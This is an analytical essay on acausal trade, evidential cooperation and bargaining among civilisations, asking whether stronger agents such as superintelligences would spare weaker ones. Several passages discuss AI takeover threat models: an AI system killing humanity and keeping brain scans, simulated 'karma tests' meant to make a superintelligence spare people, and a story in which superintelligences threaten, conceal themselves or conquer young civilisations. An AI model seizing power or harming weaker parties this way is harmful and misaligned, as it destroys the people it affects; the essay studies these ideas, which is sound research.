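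Suppose two peoples, Ash and Birch, are deciding how to use a tract of land. A share *x* goes to gardens and the rest to monuments. Ash's utility is *x*, and Birch's is 1 − *x*. Birch then makes itself care 1,000 times as much about monuments. If they maximize the sum of their utilities, *x* + 1,000(1 − *x*), then *x* is 0 and there are no gardens. If they maximize the product, 1,000*x*(1 − *x*), then *x* is a half, as it was before Birch changed. Multiplying protects Ash from this trick, but only if the two have settled on it beforehand.

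Critch's reply shows that some norms have to come first, but these might be only a few rules about how to merge. Norms still have an advantage for weaker parties, because Ash could follow a simple rule without knowing what everybody wants and how strongly, but would need that information to compute the combined goal.

A second difficulty, which Dai raised, is that much of the society Critch describes might consist of AI systems with goals their makers never intended, which would make its values even harder to guess. Dai thinks human civilisation faces a very high risk from AI and sees no reason to think it unusual. Another commenter expected the members with the most resources to be those that had expanded most aggressively. Ash can't find out what such a society values by asking what Ash's own people would approve of.

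Another commenter, who expects no useful general patterns in acausal trade, objects that a party needs perfectly accurate simulations of arbitrary partners to trade with them. Someone else had compared distant civilisations to people on Earth. We can predict roughly how people behave using ideas such as government, culture and the economy, without simulating each person, and a coarse picture of all civilisations might similarly be enough to show which deals are worth making. This person conceded that the comparison might fail for anything outside our universe, because some of the stronger arguments for it rest on this universe's physics.

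Both may be partly right. Knowing about economies helps us predict how many people will pay their debts, but not whether a particular stranger will. Norms require only the first kind of prediction, provided that the members' choices are correlated enough to solve the free-rider problem. Otherwise, Ash needs to know about Birch in particular, and a coarse picture doesn't include that information.

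### Newcomers and parties who may not count

Critch notes that even a norm that held throughout the cosmos wouldn't control behaviour as a law of physics does, since humans often treat each other badly. He strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover or obey such norms, and he doesn't offer norms as a solution to AI safety. He also rejects the worry that norms might require a species to give up its own survival, arguing that most species that exist want to exist and so wouldn't have agreed to such a rule.

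Nesov thought that norms among distant civilisations could probably be worked out but would be of little use to humanity now. He compared the wider world of powerful minds to a jungle and humans to foolish explorers. The inhabitants may have settled into an equilibrium with each other, but their norms needn't protect newcomers. When a civilisation first builds very powerful AI, the parties haven't all reasoned their way to an equilibrium, and he expected ruinous bargains during this period. Critch agreed that existing norms were unlikely to determine how the period turns out, and said his essay had made the same point.

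A later reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* agreed that abstract reasoning would usually replace literal simulation, and that thinking about the acausal economy as a whole is useful. But the reviewer doubted that human morality is a good guide to what that economy values, because human morality reflects the peculiarities of one species and one planet, while distant norms might depend on facts about the cosmos that nobody here knows. For example, most civilisations might have a norm against drawing logarithmic spirals, which we break without knowing it. The reviewer found it plausible but far from clear that boundaries would be important, because Critch had produced little mathematics to support the idea. The reviewer also doubted that Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma are the right model, since searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend these arguments far beyond simple programs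 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The example of the spirals shows how badly a weaker party could misjudge a norm, but some norms are less open to this error than others. A civilisation can work out that stable boundaries are useful from what it needs in order to function, but it can't derive a hatred of spirals that way. Such derivations are the best evidence a weaker party has, though they are better evidence of how civilisations organise themselves than of how they treat outsiders who can offer them little.

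The reviewer's last doubt is about those outsiders. People usually justify kindness to others by saying that others will then be kind to them, but an agent with little to fear will find this less persuasive. It is also unclear who counts as one of the others, and humans might not be advanced enough to qualify. Or the society might have a norm about how strong parties should treat weak ones, and might judge humans by how they have treated animals. The reviewer suggests that humans may then already count as defectors, whom others are free to cheat.

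## Cooperating with a population known only in outline

Ash may not know which norms distant civilisations follow, or whether those norms cover a people like its own. But if its scholars think the matter through and decide to carve monuments, that is some evidence that others who think as they do will decide to help peoples unlike themselves. This is the idea behind evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld (2017) introduced as "multiverse-wide superrationality" in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.

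The argument starts from a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each answer a letter without consulting one another. A player who cooperates gives $2 to each of the other 19, and a player who defects takes $5. If everyone defects, each gets $5, and if everyone cooperates, each gets $38. Suppose one player's cooperation is evidence that raises the probability of each other player cooperating by δ. By cooperating, he gives up $5 and expects 38δ dollars more from the others, so he should cooperate if δ is above about 13 per cent. The players don't have to be near-copies, because each choice is evidence about 19 people at once.

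A large universe may contain far more than 19 others. If cooperating makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it adds 10 million cooperators on average. Agents whose choices are unrelated to one's own don't change this number, however many there are.

Help can come from parties other than those one has helped. In another of Oesterheld's games, six people stand in a circle, and each can either give $5 to the next person or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person who gave to him, but if they all reason alike, someone who gives can expect the person behind him to give too. Ash could therefore carve for a people who will never plant a garden, as long as its choice is evidence that another people will.

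### What each party has to estimate

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sorts civilisations into types. A type specifies what a civilisation values and what it can do for the values of each other type. If there are *n* civilisations and *n* is large, the value that Ash can expect from the others under a given plan is

(*n* − 1) × ∑ *p*<sub>k</sub>*u*<sub>k</sub>,

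where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability that another civilisation is of type *k*, and *u*<sub>k</sub> is the value that a civilisation of that type would produce for Ash by following the plan.

Ash therefore has to estimate which values exist, how common they are and what each type of agent can supply. It also needs some idea of how its own choice correlates with the other agents' choices. It doesn't have to single out Birch or simulate anyone. Treutlein thinks humans might be able to take part in ECL, but that trade based on mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

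The formula multiplies how common a type is by what it supplies, so a rare type that supplies a lot can matter as much as a common one that supplies little. It assumes that value adds up across places, which is true for a population that wants as many gardens as possible, but not for one that cares about the average happiness of everyone who exists.

Rough estimates of other parties' values may be good enough, depending on how those values are spread. According to Oesterheld, a slightly wrong guess may produce something nobody wants if values form tight clusters with gaps between them, but if they fill a continuous region, it merely benefits different cooperators from the ones intended.

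We cannot help some types of civilisation. One example is a civilisation of superb mathematicians who want only new theorems, and who would find any theorem we could prove before we did. A weaker party may often have this problem with a stronger one, because the stronger party can already make most of what it wants. A party that knows too little to help anyone now can try to ensure that its descendants cooperate, since they may be better at working out what others value.

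Trade also shrinks when types doubt each other's existence. Treutlein models two types whose spending has diminishing returns, with value growing as the square root of the resources spent. The gains from trade fall roughly with the square of the probability each type assigns to the other's existence, because each spends less on the other's values and whatever the other spends counts for less. If value instead grows with the logarithm of resources, the gains fall more slowly.

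### One compromise for everybody

Ash still has to decide how much to do for others. Oesterheld argues that all cooperators should pursue the same compromise, a weighted sum of everything they value, much like the merged goal that Wei Dai suggested to Critch. If each party gave in to the temptation to count its own values double, neither would give up 1 unit of value to provide the other with 1.5, and both would miss the gain from exchanging such favors.

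Treutlein proves that, when each party's options vary smoothly, parties that use different weights always miss some possible gain. Suppose Ash could still make two more monuments by making one fewer garden, and Birch could make two more gardens by making one fewer monument. If both switched, there would be one more monument and one more garden in total.

Choosing the weights is harder because a utility function has no natural scale, so "equal weight" has no meaning until somebody chooses a scale. A common method sets each party's worst possible outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Oesterheld objects that under this method, a millionaire who compromised with a beggar would devote half her resources to his wishes and get little back. He prefers weights that give every party the same expected gain, perhaps adjusted for the resources each contributes.

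He also considered it promising to scale utilities by their variance, which measures how widely they are spread across the possible outcomes. Treutlein answers with an example in which two players would each get 0 without a compromise, but −1 and 3 with variance scaling, so the first player has no reason to join. Treutlein therefore starts from bargaining theory, which picks an outcome directly, and derives the weights from that outcome.

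### A partner ten times as rich

Suppose Ash has 1 unit of labour and Birch has 10. On Ash, a unit makes either 1 garden or 3 monuments. On Birch, it makes either 1 monument or 3 gardens. If each works only for itself, Ash produces 1 garden and Birch produces 10 monuments.

If they cooperate, Ash carves full time and Birch moves *x* units of labour from monuments to gardens. There are then 3*x* gardens and 13 − *x* monuments, so Ash gains 3*x* − 1 and Birch gains 3 − *x*. Both gain if *x* is between 1/3 and 3.

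The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains. Here, (3*x* − 1)(3 − *x*) is highest when *x* is 5/3, so Birch spends a sixth of its labour on gardens. Ash gets 5 gardens instead of 1, and Birch gets about 11.3 monuments instead of 10. Ash also does better than it would with a partner as poor as itself, which could plant only 3 gardens.

A rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could gain. If both peoples worked only for Ash, there would be 31 gardens, a gain of 30. If both worked only for Birch, there would be 13 monuments, a gain of 3. Ash's gain must therefore be ten times Birch's.

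The figures are the same if Birch's kind is ten times as numerous as Ash's instead of ten times as rich. But Treutlein describes a version of the Nash solution for bargaining under uncertainty, due to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, that weights each type by its prior probability, so Birch's kind would then have ten times the weight of Ash's.

| Rule | Share of Birch's labour spent on gardens | Gardens | Monuments |
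|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0% | 1 | 10 |
| Nash, weighted by numbers | 5.8% | 1.7 | 12.4 |
| Nash | 16.7% | 5 | 11.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 23.8% | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| A garden counts as much as a monument | 100% | 30 | 3 |

The last row is the case of the beggar and the millionaire. Birch loses 7 monuments, and it loses the same number if each people's utility runs from 0 to 1.

Ash carves full time under every rule except the first. It can work out its own part without knowing how stronger parties divide the gains, but it needs to expect Birch to spend more than a thirtieth of its labour on gardens. Treutlein's own example is similarly lopsided. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and only Bob's values have diminishing returns. Under the Nash solution, Bob spends 63 per cent of his resources on Alice's values, while Alice spends about 18 per cent of hers on Bob's. Alice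 ends up about 13 per cent better off and Bob about 22 per cent.

Treutlein also proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as no cooperation can be an equilibrium if each player treats the others' choices as depending on its own. Every value of *x* from 1/3 to 3 therefore qualifies, so the players need another criterion to choose one. He expects many civilisations to find the Nash solution because it is simple and follows from several sets of plausible principles. His literature searches also found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on its rival, though he grants that this may partly reflect Nash's fame.

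With more than two parties, the rich could leave the poor out. Ash contributes 3 monuments, so the others would do better without it if including it meant giving up more than 3. Treutlein finds that a group can sometimes gain by abandoning the Nash solution in this way. Oesterheld warns that a party that looks for reasons to exclude fellow cooperators has evidence that others are looking for reasons to exclude it. His warning applies less to a party so rich that the others would lose too much by excluding it.

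The division also depends on when the parties choose it. Suppose each people had been equally likely to be the rich one, and both had agreed on a rule before finding out which was. Under the rule in the last row, each would get an average of 16.5 of whatever it wanted, compared with 5.5 without cooperation and about 8.2 under the Nash solution. Oesterheld uses a similar example about sharing cake to argue for keeping to weights chosen in ignorance, even if they turn out badly for oneself. Birch would then accept 3 monuments instead of 10. But Birch may never have been ignorant of its own wealth, and Ash can't tell whether Birch would follow a rule it never had the chance to agree to in ignorance.

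### How much correlation the bargain needs

These figures assume that each party does its share if the other does. Suppose instead that each party's cooperation raises the probability of the other's by only δ. Under Oesterheld's condition, a party cooperates if the other's help is worth more than its own sacrifice divided by δ. This is the same as the earlier condition for a partner who must act blind. Ash gives up 1 garden for a chance at 3*x*, so it needs 3*x*δ > 1. Birch gives up *x* monuments for a chance at 3, so it needs 3δ > *x*.

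Under the Nash solution, Ash needs δ to be above 1/5, and Birch needs it to be above 5/9. The richer party needs the stronger correlation because it gives up more relative to what it stands to receive. The two conditions are easiest to meet together when *x* is 1, where each party needs δ to be above 1/3. If δ is barely above that, the two can only exchange labour unit for unit, and Ash gains nothing from Birch's other nine units.

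In a large population, Ash's choice is also evidence about other peoples like its own, who give up gardens when they carve. Together, those gardens matter far more than the one Ash gives up. If Ash's kind and Birch's kind are equally numerous, Ash should carve when 3*x* times its correlation with Birch's kind is greater than its correlation with its own kind. The thresholds of 1/5 and 5/9 then apply to the ratio between the two correlations. A tiny correlation with stronger parties can be enough, but only if the correlation with one's own kind isn't much larger.

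Treutlein notes that a civilisation may well expect its own type to reason as it does but doubt that other types do. In his model, doubting that a type reasons similarly has the same effect as believing that the type is rarer.

### When the stronger party understands more

A stronger party may know the population so well that its own choice gives it no further evidence about what the others will do. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a player in Hofstadter's game is about to post a card marked "C" when he meets a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the answers. The worker tells him that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. His own choice no longer affects how many of the others he expects to cooperate, so he does better to defect. The same would be true if the worker had said that everyone else was cooperating.

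If Birch can compute how many peoples like Ash's will carve, it is in the same position. Its δ is zero, so no positive *x* meets its condition, and Ash again has no reason to carve.

Differences in reasoning could also break the correlation. Oesterheld points out that acting for a particular reason is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. Birch may know of considerations that Ash's scholars have never imagined, in which case their choice is evidence only about agents whose reasoning went no further than theirs. Oesterheld also suggests that two AI systems built on the same decision theory may correlate more closely than two humans. Strong agents might then gain most by cooperating with each other, though he leaves open how much cooperators would cluster in this way.

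However, knowledge does not harm a party that has already committed itself. If all the players had resolved to cooperate whatever the postal worker told them, his news would have been better and would not have changed their choices. Birch could likewise use policy selection, but would face the familiar difficulty of choosing a policy early enough.

Only the two parties' decisions about whether to cooperate need to be correlated, not the rest of their thinking. Oesterheld argues that agents with very different values and ways of estimating probabilities can share a decision theory. This seems right for a stronger party that decides by a short argument Ash could also find, but much less convincing for one that has spent ages looking for exceptions. Birch might also be able to predict peoples like Ash's but not its own equals. Its choice would then still be evidence about what those equals choose,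 which could give it a reason to cooperate, though not necessarily with Ash.

Treutlein identifies a deeper problem. Neither party can settle how strong the correlation is before choosing, because what Ash should infer from carving depends on what Birch would infer from planting, and vice versa. The regress that ECL seemed to avoid by giving up simulation returns when the parties try to work out the correlation exactly. A reader of his draft cited this as one reason to doubt that ECL has practical implications for humans. CLR's *Overview* of the field lists several pieces from 2023 on related questions, including *Asymmetric ECL*, *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?* and *ECL with AI*, though CLR no longer treats ECL as a research priority.

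The correlation could be negative, in which case Ash's carving would be evidence that stronger parties don't plant. Oesterheld finds this implausible for agents in general, since learning that a randomly chosen agent cooperates should raise one's estimate of how many others do. He also shows that choices in a large group can't be strongly negatively correlated on average. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Among *n* agents, the average covariance between two choices (a measure of how much they vary together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is almost zero when *n* is large.

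This limit applies to the average over all pairs, so it doesn't establish how a weak party's choice relates to a strong party's. A population can reach the lower limit by splitting into two equal halves, where everyone in a half makes the same choice, the other half always makes the opposite one, and each half is as likely to cooperate as to defect. If the weak formed one half and the strong the other, Ash's choice would be excellent evidence that other weak peoples choose the same and that every strong one chooses the opposite.

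## Why a stronger agent might keep a norm that protects weaker ones

A stronger party might treat weaker ones well, even if its choice is no evidence about theirs, because it may itself be weaker than someone else. Suppose a small people called Fern lives on one of Birch's moons, which Birch could quarry for stone. Fern can't resist and has nothing to sell that Birch couldn't take. But Birch doesn't know that it is the strongest civilisation in existence. If it isn't, it might benefit from a norm under which the strong leave the weak alone.

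### Insurance against being the weaker one

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017, first published about five years earlier) dramatizes this idea. An AI system called 9-tsiak wakes up in a universe 12.8 billion years old and calculates that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence. It expects an older one to destroy it, so it plans weapons that could do enough damage to win some concessions. Since it will have to negotiate eventually, it simulates the oldest superintelligence and opens talks at once. The simulated "Older Brother" replies that it is frightened too. It is in fact the oldest, but it couldn't know that when it woke up, and it also began by working out terms of surrender.

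Older Brother describes two stars a thousand light years apart, each with a civilisation at about the same stage. A superintelligence that emerges at one star can't tell whether it is the first or whether a rival emerged at the other within the last thousand years. Each therefore promises that, if it turns out to be the stronger, it will protect the other's values as long as this isn't too inconvenient. They might both adopt an average of their values, which the story calls a "values handshake", or the stronger might leave the weaker its own star.

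Suppose the stronger agent would otherwise take both stars, and each agent is equally likely to be the stronger. Each then expects one star on average without the promise and is guaranteed one with it, so an agent that values two stars exactly twice as much as one gains nothing by promising. A commenter on the story notes that an AI system with such values would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half.

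The promise makes sense for agents with diminishing returns. If value grows as the square root of the number of stars, a 50 per cent chance of two stars is worth 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, while one certain star is worth 1. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that human values have diminishing returns, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. Even agents without diminishing returns can gain from a values handshake if a shared star serves each set of values more than half as well as a star devoted to it alone.

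The promise also works as insurance only while an agent is unsure whether it is the stronger. If an agent values resources by their square root and has probability *w* of being the stronger, it expects *w*√2 from the gamble, so it should refuse the promise if *w* is above about 71 per cent. Once Birch knows that it is stronger than Fern, it has no reason to insure itself against Fern. It would spare Fern only if it had chosen its policy before finding out, and it may always have known. Bostrom similarly says that some prudential reasons for following norms depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better informed civilisation may no longer have.

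Birch may still be unsure how it compares with civilisations it hasn't met. But if each civilisation spares weaker ones only because it hopes the next one up will do the same, the norm survives only if they all stay unsure. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest would have no reason to spare anybody. The second strongest would foresee this and have no reason to either, and so on down the ranking until no civilisation kept the norm.

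The superintelligences in the story also expect to meet one day, so 9-tsiak's simulation is a forecast of ordinary negotiations. A stronger civilisation that can never reach Birch can't destroy it, so Birch has no need to insure against that. Such a civilisation can give Birch a reason to spare Fern only if it controls something else Birch cares about.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, such as galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, because the universe may be infinite or one of many, and because we may be living in a simulation.

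The host controls some places that Birch cares about, and what it does there can depend on its model of how Birch behaves at home. If Birch takes this into account, the host's wishes affect what happens to Fern, even if the host can't reach either of them. The host might be benevolent and want Birch to spare Fern. Or one member of the host might want this because it expects another member to model Birch and respond to what Birch does. In both cases, Birch is now the weaker party in an acausal trade.

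Bostrom argues that humans and any superintelligence they build would have prudential and moral reasons to follow the host's norms, if it has any. He doesn't claim that these norms protect the weak. There might be one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy, or more powerful civilisations might simply have more votes. If one civilisation has a million times as much free energy as another, the weaker one has half of their combined votes under one vote per civilisation and about a millionth under one vote per joule. Bostrom advises against insisting on whichever scheme seems fairest to us.

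*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) breaks his argument into five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Advanced civilisations are rational in some useful sense.
2. Some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
4. Some of these preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

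Any of these five assumptions could fail. Advanced civilisations might hide from each other, sleep for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient, or take no interest in what happens elsewhere. As an illustration, if each assumption had a 50 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the probability of all five holding would be 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

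According to the same critique, a norm lasts because many parties expect one another to comply, while a rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it with negligible effort is domination. If one civilisation is far ahead of the rest, Birch might mistake its orders for a cosmic norm, and those orders could require Birch to clear Fern's moon. The critique also describes coordination without contact as the most speculative way for norms to form, because it relies on similarities between civilisations that may be radically different.

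### Simulations that test for kindness

A stronger agent could also control Birch's fate by having created the world that Birch lives in. Matolcsi traces the idea of using simulations to make an AI system spare people to Rolf Nelson, who raised it on a message board in 2007. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) extends it to strong agents in general. People who one day have enough computing power would simulate worlds in which some agent believes it rules everything. If the agent spares a little for weaker agents, the simulators would introduce themselves and give it far more resources in their own world. If it treats weaker agents harshly, the simulators would be less generous but would avoid punishing it severely, because somebody may be testing them too.

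A superintelligence might work out mathematically which kinds of agent come to power, and conclude that nobody is left to test it. The simulators therefore edit their subjects' minds so that false mathematics seems proven. In one example, a cabal of old women rules a simulated world by magic. Whenever they try to reason about the universe from first principles, the simulators make them believe that magic is mathematically necessary. A few years later, the simulators bring the women out, tell them the truth, and reward them if they were merciful. An agent that knows such tests are possible can't be sure that its own mathematics is sound.

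Soares expects a superintelligence to recognise the real world when it gets there, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run. For example, an agent that can factor certain enormous numbers must really have a lot of computing power. This is a strong objection to people testing a mind more capable than their own, but a much weaker one if the simulators are stronger than their subject and can edit its beliefs.

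Some illustrative numbers show what such tests would have to achieve. Let *c* be the cost of sparing the weak, *u* the probability that a still stronger agent exists and will respond to how Birch behaves, and *R* the value of the reward it might give. Let *d* be the probability that such an agent rewards kindness minus the probability that it rewards the opposite. Sparing Fern is worthwhile for Birch if

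*u* × *d* × *R* > *c*.

The karma proposal asks a superintelligence to spend only 0.0000001 per cent of its universe on being kind, which is one billionth. Suppose the reward is worth as much as a whole universe, and *u* is 1 in 1,000:

| Share of the universe that sparing the weak costs | *d* must be more than |
|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.000001 |
| One millionth | 0.001 |
| One ten-thousandth | 0.1 |
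| One hundredth | 10, which is impossible |

A rather unlikely judge can therefore justify a tiny kindness but not a large one. Under the proposal, the reward could be a googolplex times as many paperclips as the agent would otherwise have. But if *d* is zero, no reward is large enough to justify kindness, and if *d* is negative, a larger reward gives the agent a stronger reason to be cruel.

Simulators could also run so many tests that nearly every agent who seems to rule a universe is in a test. Soares replies that this wouldn't sway an agent that cares about how many paperclips really exist. In his example, people ask an AI system for half the universe and promise to turn 1 per cent of it into paperclips as a reward. The system gets 51 per cent of the universe by agreeing and all of it by refusing, however many copies of the system they test.

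### Why anyone would reward kindness in particular

Soares also asks why simulators would reward an AI system for being nice to people. They might instead reward it for achieving its own goals efficiently, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. This objection implies that *d* in the formula is close to zero, so Birch has no more reason to expect a reward for sparing Fern than for quarrying the moon.

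Only some of these alternatives reduce *d*. A judge who rewards efficiency gives Birch a reason to quarry the moon, but one who rewards corkscrews doesn't, because Birch can make them somewhere else. Rewards like the one for corkscrews only compete with kindness for Birch's resources. If sparing Fern takes few enough resources, Birch may be able to please many imaginable judges at once.

In the comments on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, Matolcsi asks how an AI system could know whom its judges wanted it to protect. The judges might, for example, be crystal people who hate to see anyone break a rock. The proposer answers that the system should be kind to all weaker agents, since there are about 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach and so plenty of room. Matolcsi responds that there wouldn't be enough room if the system also had to consider looser ideas of what counts as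 an agent, or as existing. A string of 73 bits, roughly nine characters of ordinary computer text, has about 10<sup>22</sup> possible values. If each value stood for a different demand, an agent that devoted one star to each would have nothing left for itself.

Birch therefore has to judge which demands are more likely. Matolcsi accepts that "be kind to existing agents" has a fairly short description, so it might be among the first demands an AI system considers. But he doubts that a system could still treat shorter descriptions as more likely if it suspected somebody had tampered with its logic. The tampering keeps the system from ruling out a test but also makes it harder to guess what the test rewards.

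A better reason to think *d* is positive is that some parties have a motive to reward mercy. One commenter objected that a powerful civilisation that had already learned to control AI wouldn't bother with such tests. The proposer replied that any party that fears losing a conflict completely has a reason to run them, because they give its opponents a slight reason to be merciful. Parties who expect to win have much less need to influence how winners behave. One exception is a strong agent that would like Birch to destroy Fern before Fern becomes a rival. One commenter on Alexander's story recommends this policy of killing younger competitors and the civilisations that might create them.

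The rewards also have to come from parties who feared losing but went on to win, since the losers have nothing to give. If few parties did, or if they control little, kindness has only a small advantage, though that might still justify giving weaker agents a billionth of the universe.

Matolcsi would start with judges whose motives are easier to guess. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, the universe keeps splitting into branches. Humans might win in some of the branches that have split since the release of ChatGPT, and AI systems in others, and he suggests a bargain between these winners. An AI system in one branch would know a lot about the humans who won in another, including whom they would want it to spare. The parties could later extend the bargain to more distant branches and eventually to worlds where logic itself seems different, though he thinks there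 is a decent chance that this last step won't work at all.

The judges nearest to Birch would be peoples from versions of its own history in which Fern became the stronger of the two. If Fern could never have become the stronger, it has to rely on more distant judges, and Birch will find it harder to guess what they want.

### Outsiders who might pay for the weak

Birch might also spare Fern because a third party rewards it for doing so. Soares thinks an AI system that killed everyone might first scan their brains and keep the scans, in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. Friendly aliens might then give the people in the scans a small region to live in. Soares attributes this outcome to the aliens' compassion and competence, not to any bargain between the people and the AI system.

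A stronger agent might spare a weaker one because a third party would do something for it in return. Suppose Birch is stronger than Fern, and Ash, who cares about Fern, is willing to carve monuments for Birch if Birch leaves Fern alone. As in any other acausal trade, Ash must be more willing to carve them when Birch spares Fern. Fern doesn't have to understand any of this, so outsiders could protect even a people that can't reason about distant agents.

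Soares doubts that distant benefactors would choose to spend their resources this way. To save people from a paperclip maker, they would have to make paperclips in exchange, and making paperclips takes the fewest resources in the paperclip maker's own universe. They could support more flourishing lives in universes where a friendly AI system is already in charge. Even a benefactor willing to make the trade would have many other uses for its resources, and Soares sees no reason why it should choose our survival over giant gold obelisks.

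Suppose Ash could use the same labour either to support 100 lives at home or to compensate Birch for sparing 100 lives on Fern's moon. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the bargain fails, the labour saves only 80 of Fern's people on average. Ash should make the bargain only if each of those lives matters to it at least 1.25 times as much as a life it could support at home. This could easily be true if Ash cares more about saving people who already exist than about creating new ones, or already has as many people at home as it wants. Ash might also be much better at carving monuments than at supporting people, in which case it would give up relatively little at home to save Fern's people. Soares accepts that aliens with more matter than they can put to good use might give some up to save a few species, though he considers this little reason for hope.

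The karma proposal treats this kind of purchase as zero-sum. If an AI system counts paperclips everywhere, anyone who pays it to spare people must make at least as many paperclips elsewhere as it gives up, which leaves less room for people overall. The proposal tries to avoid this by insuring both sides against a logical fact, which is how hard it is to make AI share human aims. People would make some paperclips if it is easy and they win, and AI systems would spare some people if it is hard and they win instead. The deal could benefit both sides if each has diminishing returns, but they must either make it before they know the answer or act as though they had.

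### Agreements with agents who may never exist

In Alexander's story, Older Brother also asks 9-tsiak to spare any civilisation that might one day create a superintelligence. 9-tsiak refuses because "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". Older Brother answers that, if it ever exists, it will destroy any superintelligence that hadn't promised to spare its creators. 9-tsiak points out that Older Brother would by then gain nothing from carrying out the threat, but Older Brother compares itself to Parfit's hitchhiker, who pays his driver after reaching town. 9-tsiak gives in and also agrees to hide its works from young civilisations, which is how the story explains why humans have never seen aliens.

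The earlier promise was insurance, but this part of the pact is a threat. One commenter notes that carrying it out might mean fighting an opponent that had grown rich by conquering young civilisations. An agent with a policy of refusing threats would also not give in to it. Older Brother could instead offer the protection of the original pact only to those who spare young civilisations. A superintelligence that refused would then lose that protection, but nobody would have threatened to harm it.

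The same commenter argues that any agent deciding whether to spare young civilisations already exists, so conquering them can't undo its own creation. A logical decision theorist could reply that the agent's choice also bears on how older agents treated its creators. This is true only if those older agents predicted its choice or reasoned in the same way. If they spared its creators for some other reason, or never noticed them, its existence doesn't depend on its choice.

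A broader agreement might cover every possible agent, including those that never exist. If all of them could agree on a policy in advance, they would pursue a single combined goal. Nobody has any power before existing, so such an agreement needn't favour the strong. But an agent that already exists may have nothing to gain when it accepts. The agents would also need to agree on how likely each of them was to exist, and it isn't clear how hard they would have to work to exclude logically impossible agents.

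A more practical problem for agreements among real agents is that some may not take part. If half the members drop out, the benefits fall by more than half, because the rest have less reason to contribute. Trade shrinks in much the same way in Treutlein's model when types doubt each other's existence. Some agents may be so unusual that nobody else thinks of them. Others may have incompatible aims or different ideas of fairness, or their makers may have designed them not to trade acausally. An enormous number of possible partners might make up for all this, but each civilisation could only guess which of them exist.

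### When the strong and the weak can meet

Neighbours have more ordinary reasons to cooperate, but people often doubt that these would apply to a superintelligence, because humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that the main obstacle to that trade is communication rather than power. Ants could do a great deal for us. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 worth of food a day. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for that, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes, or leave our houses so that we don't have to kill them.

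We can't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a bargain for five minutes. Grace thinks very few shared concepts would be enough, since "go over there and we won't kill you" would already be a useful offer. An AI system could make such an offer to people. But she accepts that people might eventually be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to us.

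Parties who never meet can't talk to each other, so they have the same problem as the ants, however intelligent they are. Ash has to work out for itself what Birch wants and whether Birch would give anything in return. Ash also can't gain anything by moving out of Birch's way, because it isn't in the way. Fern is in Birch's way, but it can talk to Birch, so it could at least offer to move off the best stone.

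*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025), the source of the credit model described earlier, also considers two other restraints on a system that people are too weak to punish. One is competition, because a system that takes everything people have will lose their future output if they can move to a rival system's territory. The other is a lasting stake in what people produce. People who can't leave have less reason to produce once a ruler has taken everything, so a ruler that expects to stay in power gains more by taxing them than by taking everything.

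The same condition applies to both. Let *S* be what the system gets in the first period by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, and *T* what it gets in every period by taking only part. The system holds back if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, δ must be at least two thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough, and concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is short-sighted.

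This conclusion depends on *s* being less than *T*. If Birch could get 50 in every later period by clearing Fern's moon and running the quarry itself, δ would have to be at least 60/50. No amount of patience would be enough, because δ can't exceed 1. Thompson argues that people would still be worth keeping, since a superintelligence has better uses for its time than doing their work. That is plausible while its capacity is limited, but much less so if it can easily build machines that do the work better and need less room.

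Of the three restraints, only competition could work between parties who never meet, and only in a weak form. Ash could "leave" Birch by carving for some other kind of civilisation. But people in Thompson's model flee after they see a theft, whereas Ash would have to predict which kind of civilisation keeps its bargains. A lasting stake wouldn't restrain Birch, because Ash will never find out what Birch did and so won't carve any less the following year. Credit fails for the same reason. Distance does give Ash a protection that Fern lacks, since Birch can't take Ash's stone or clear its land. If Birch cheats, Ash loses only the labour it chose to spend on monuments.
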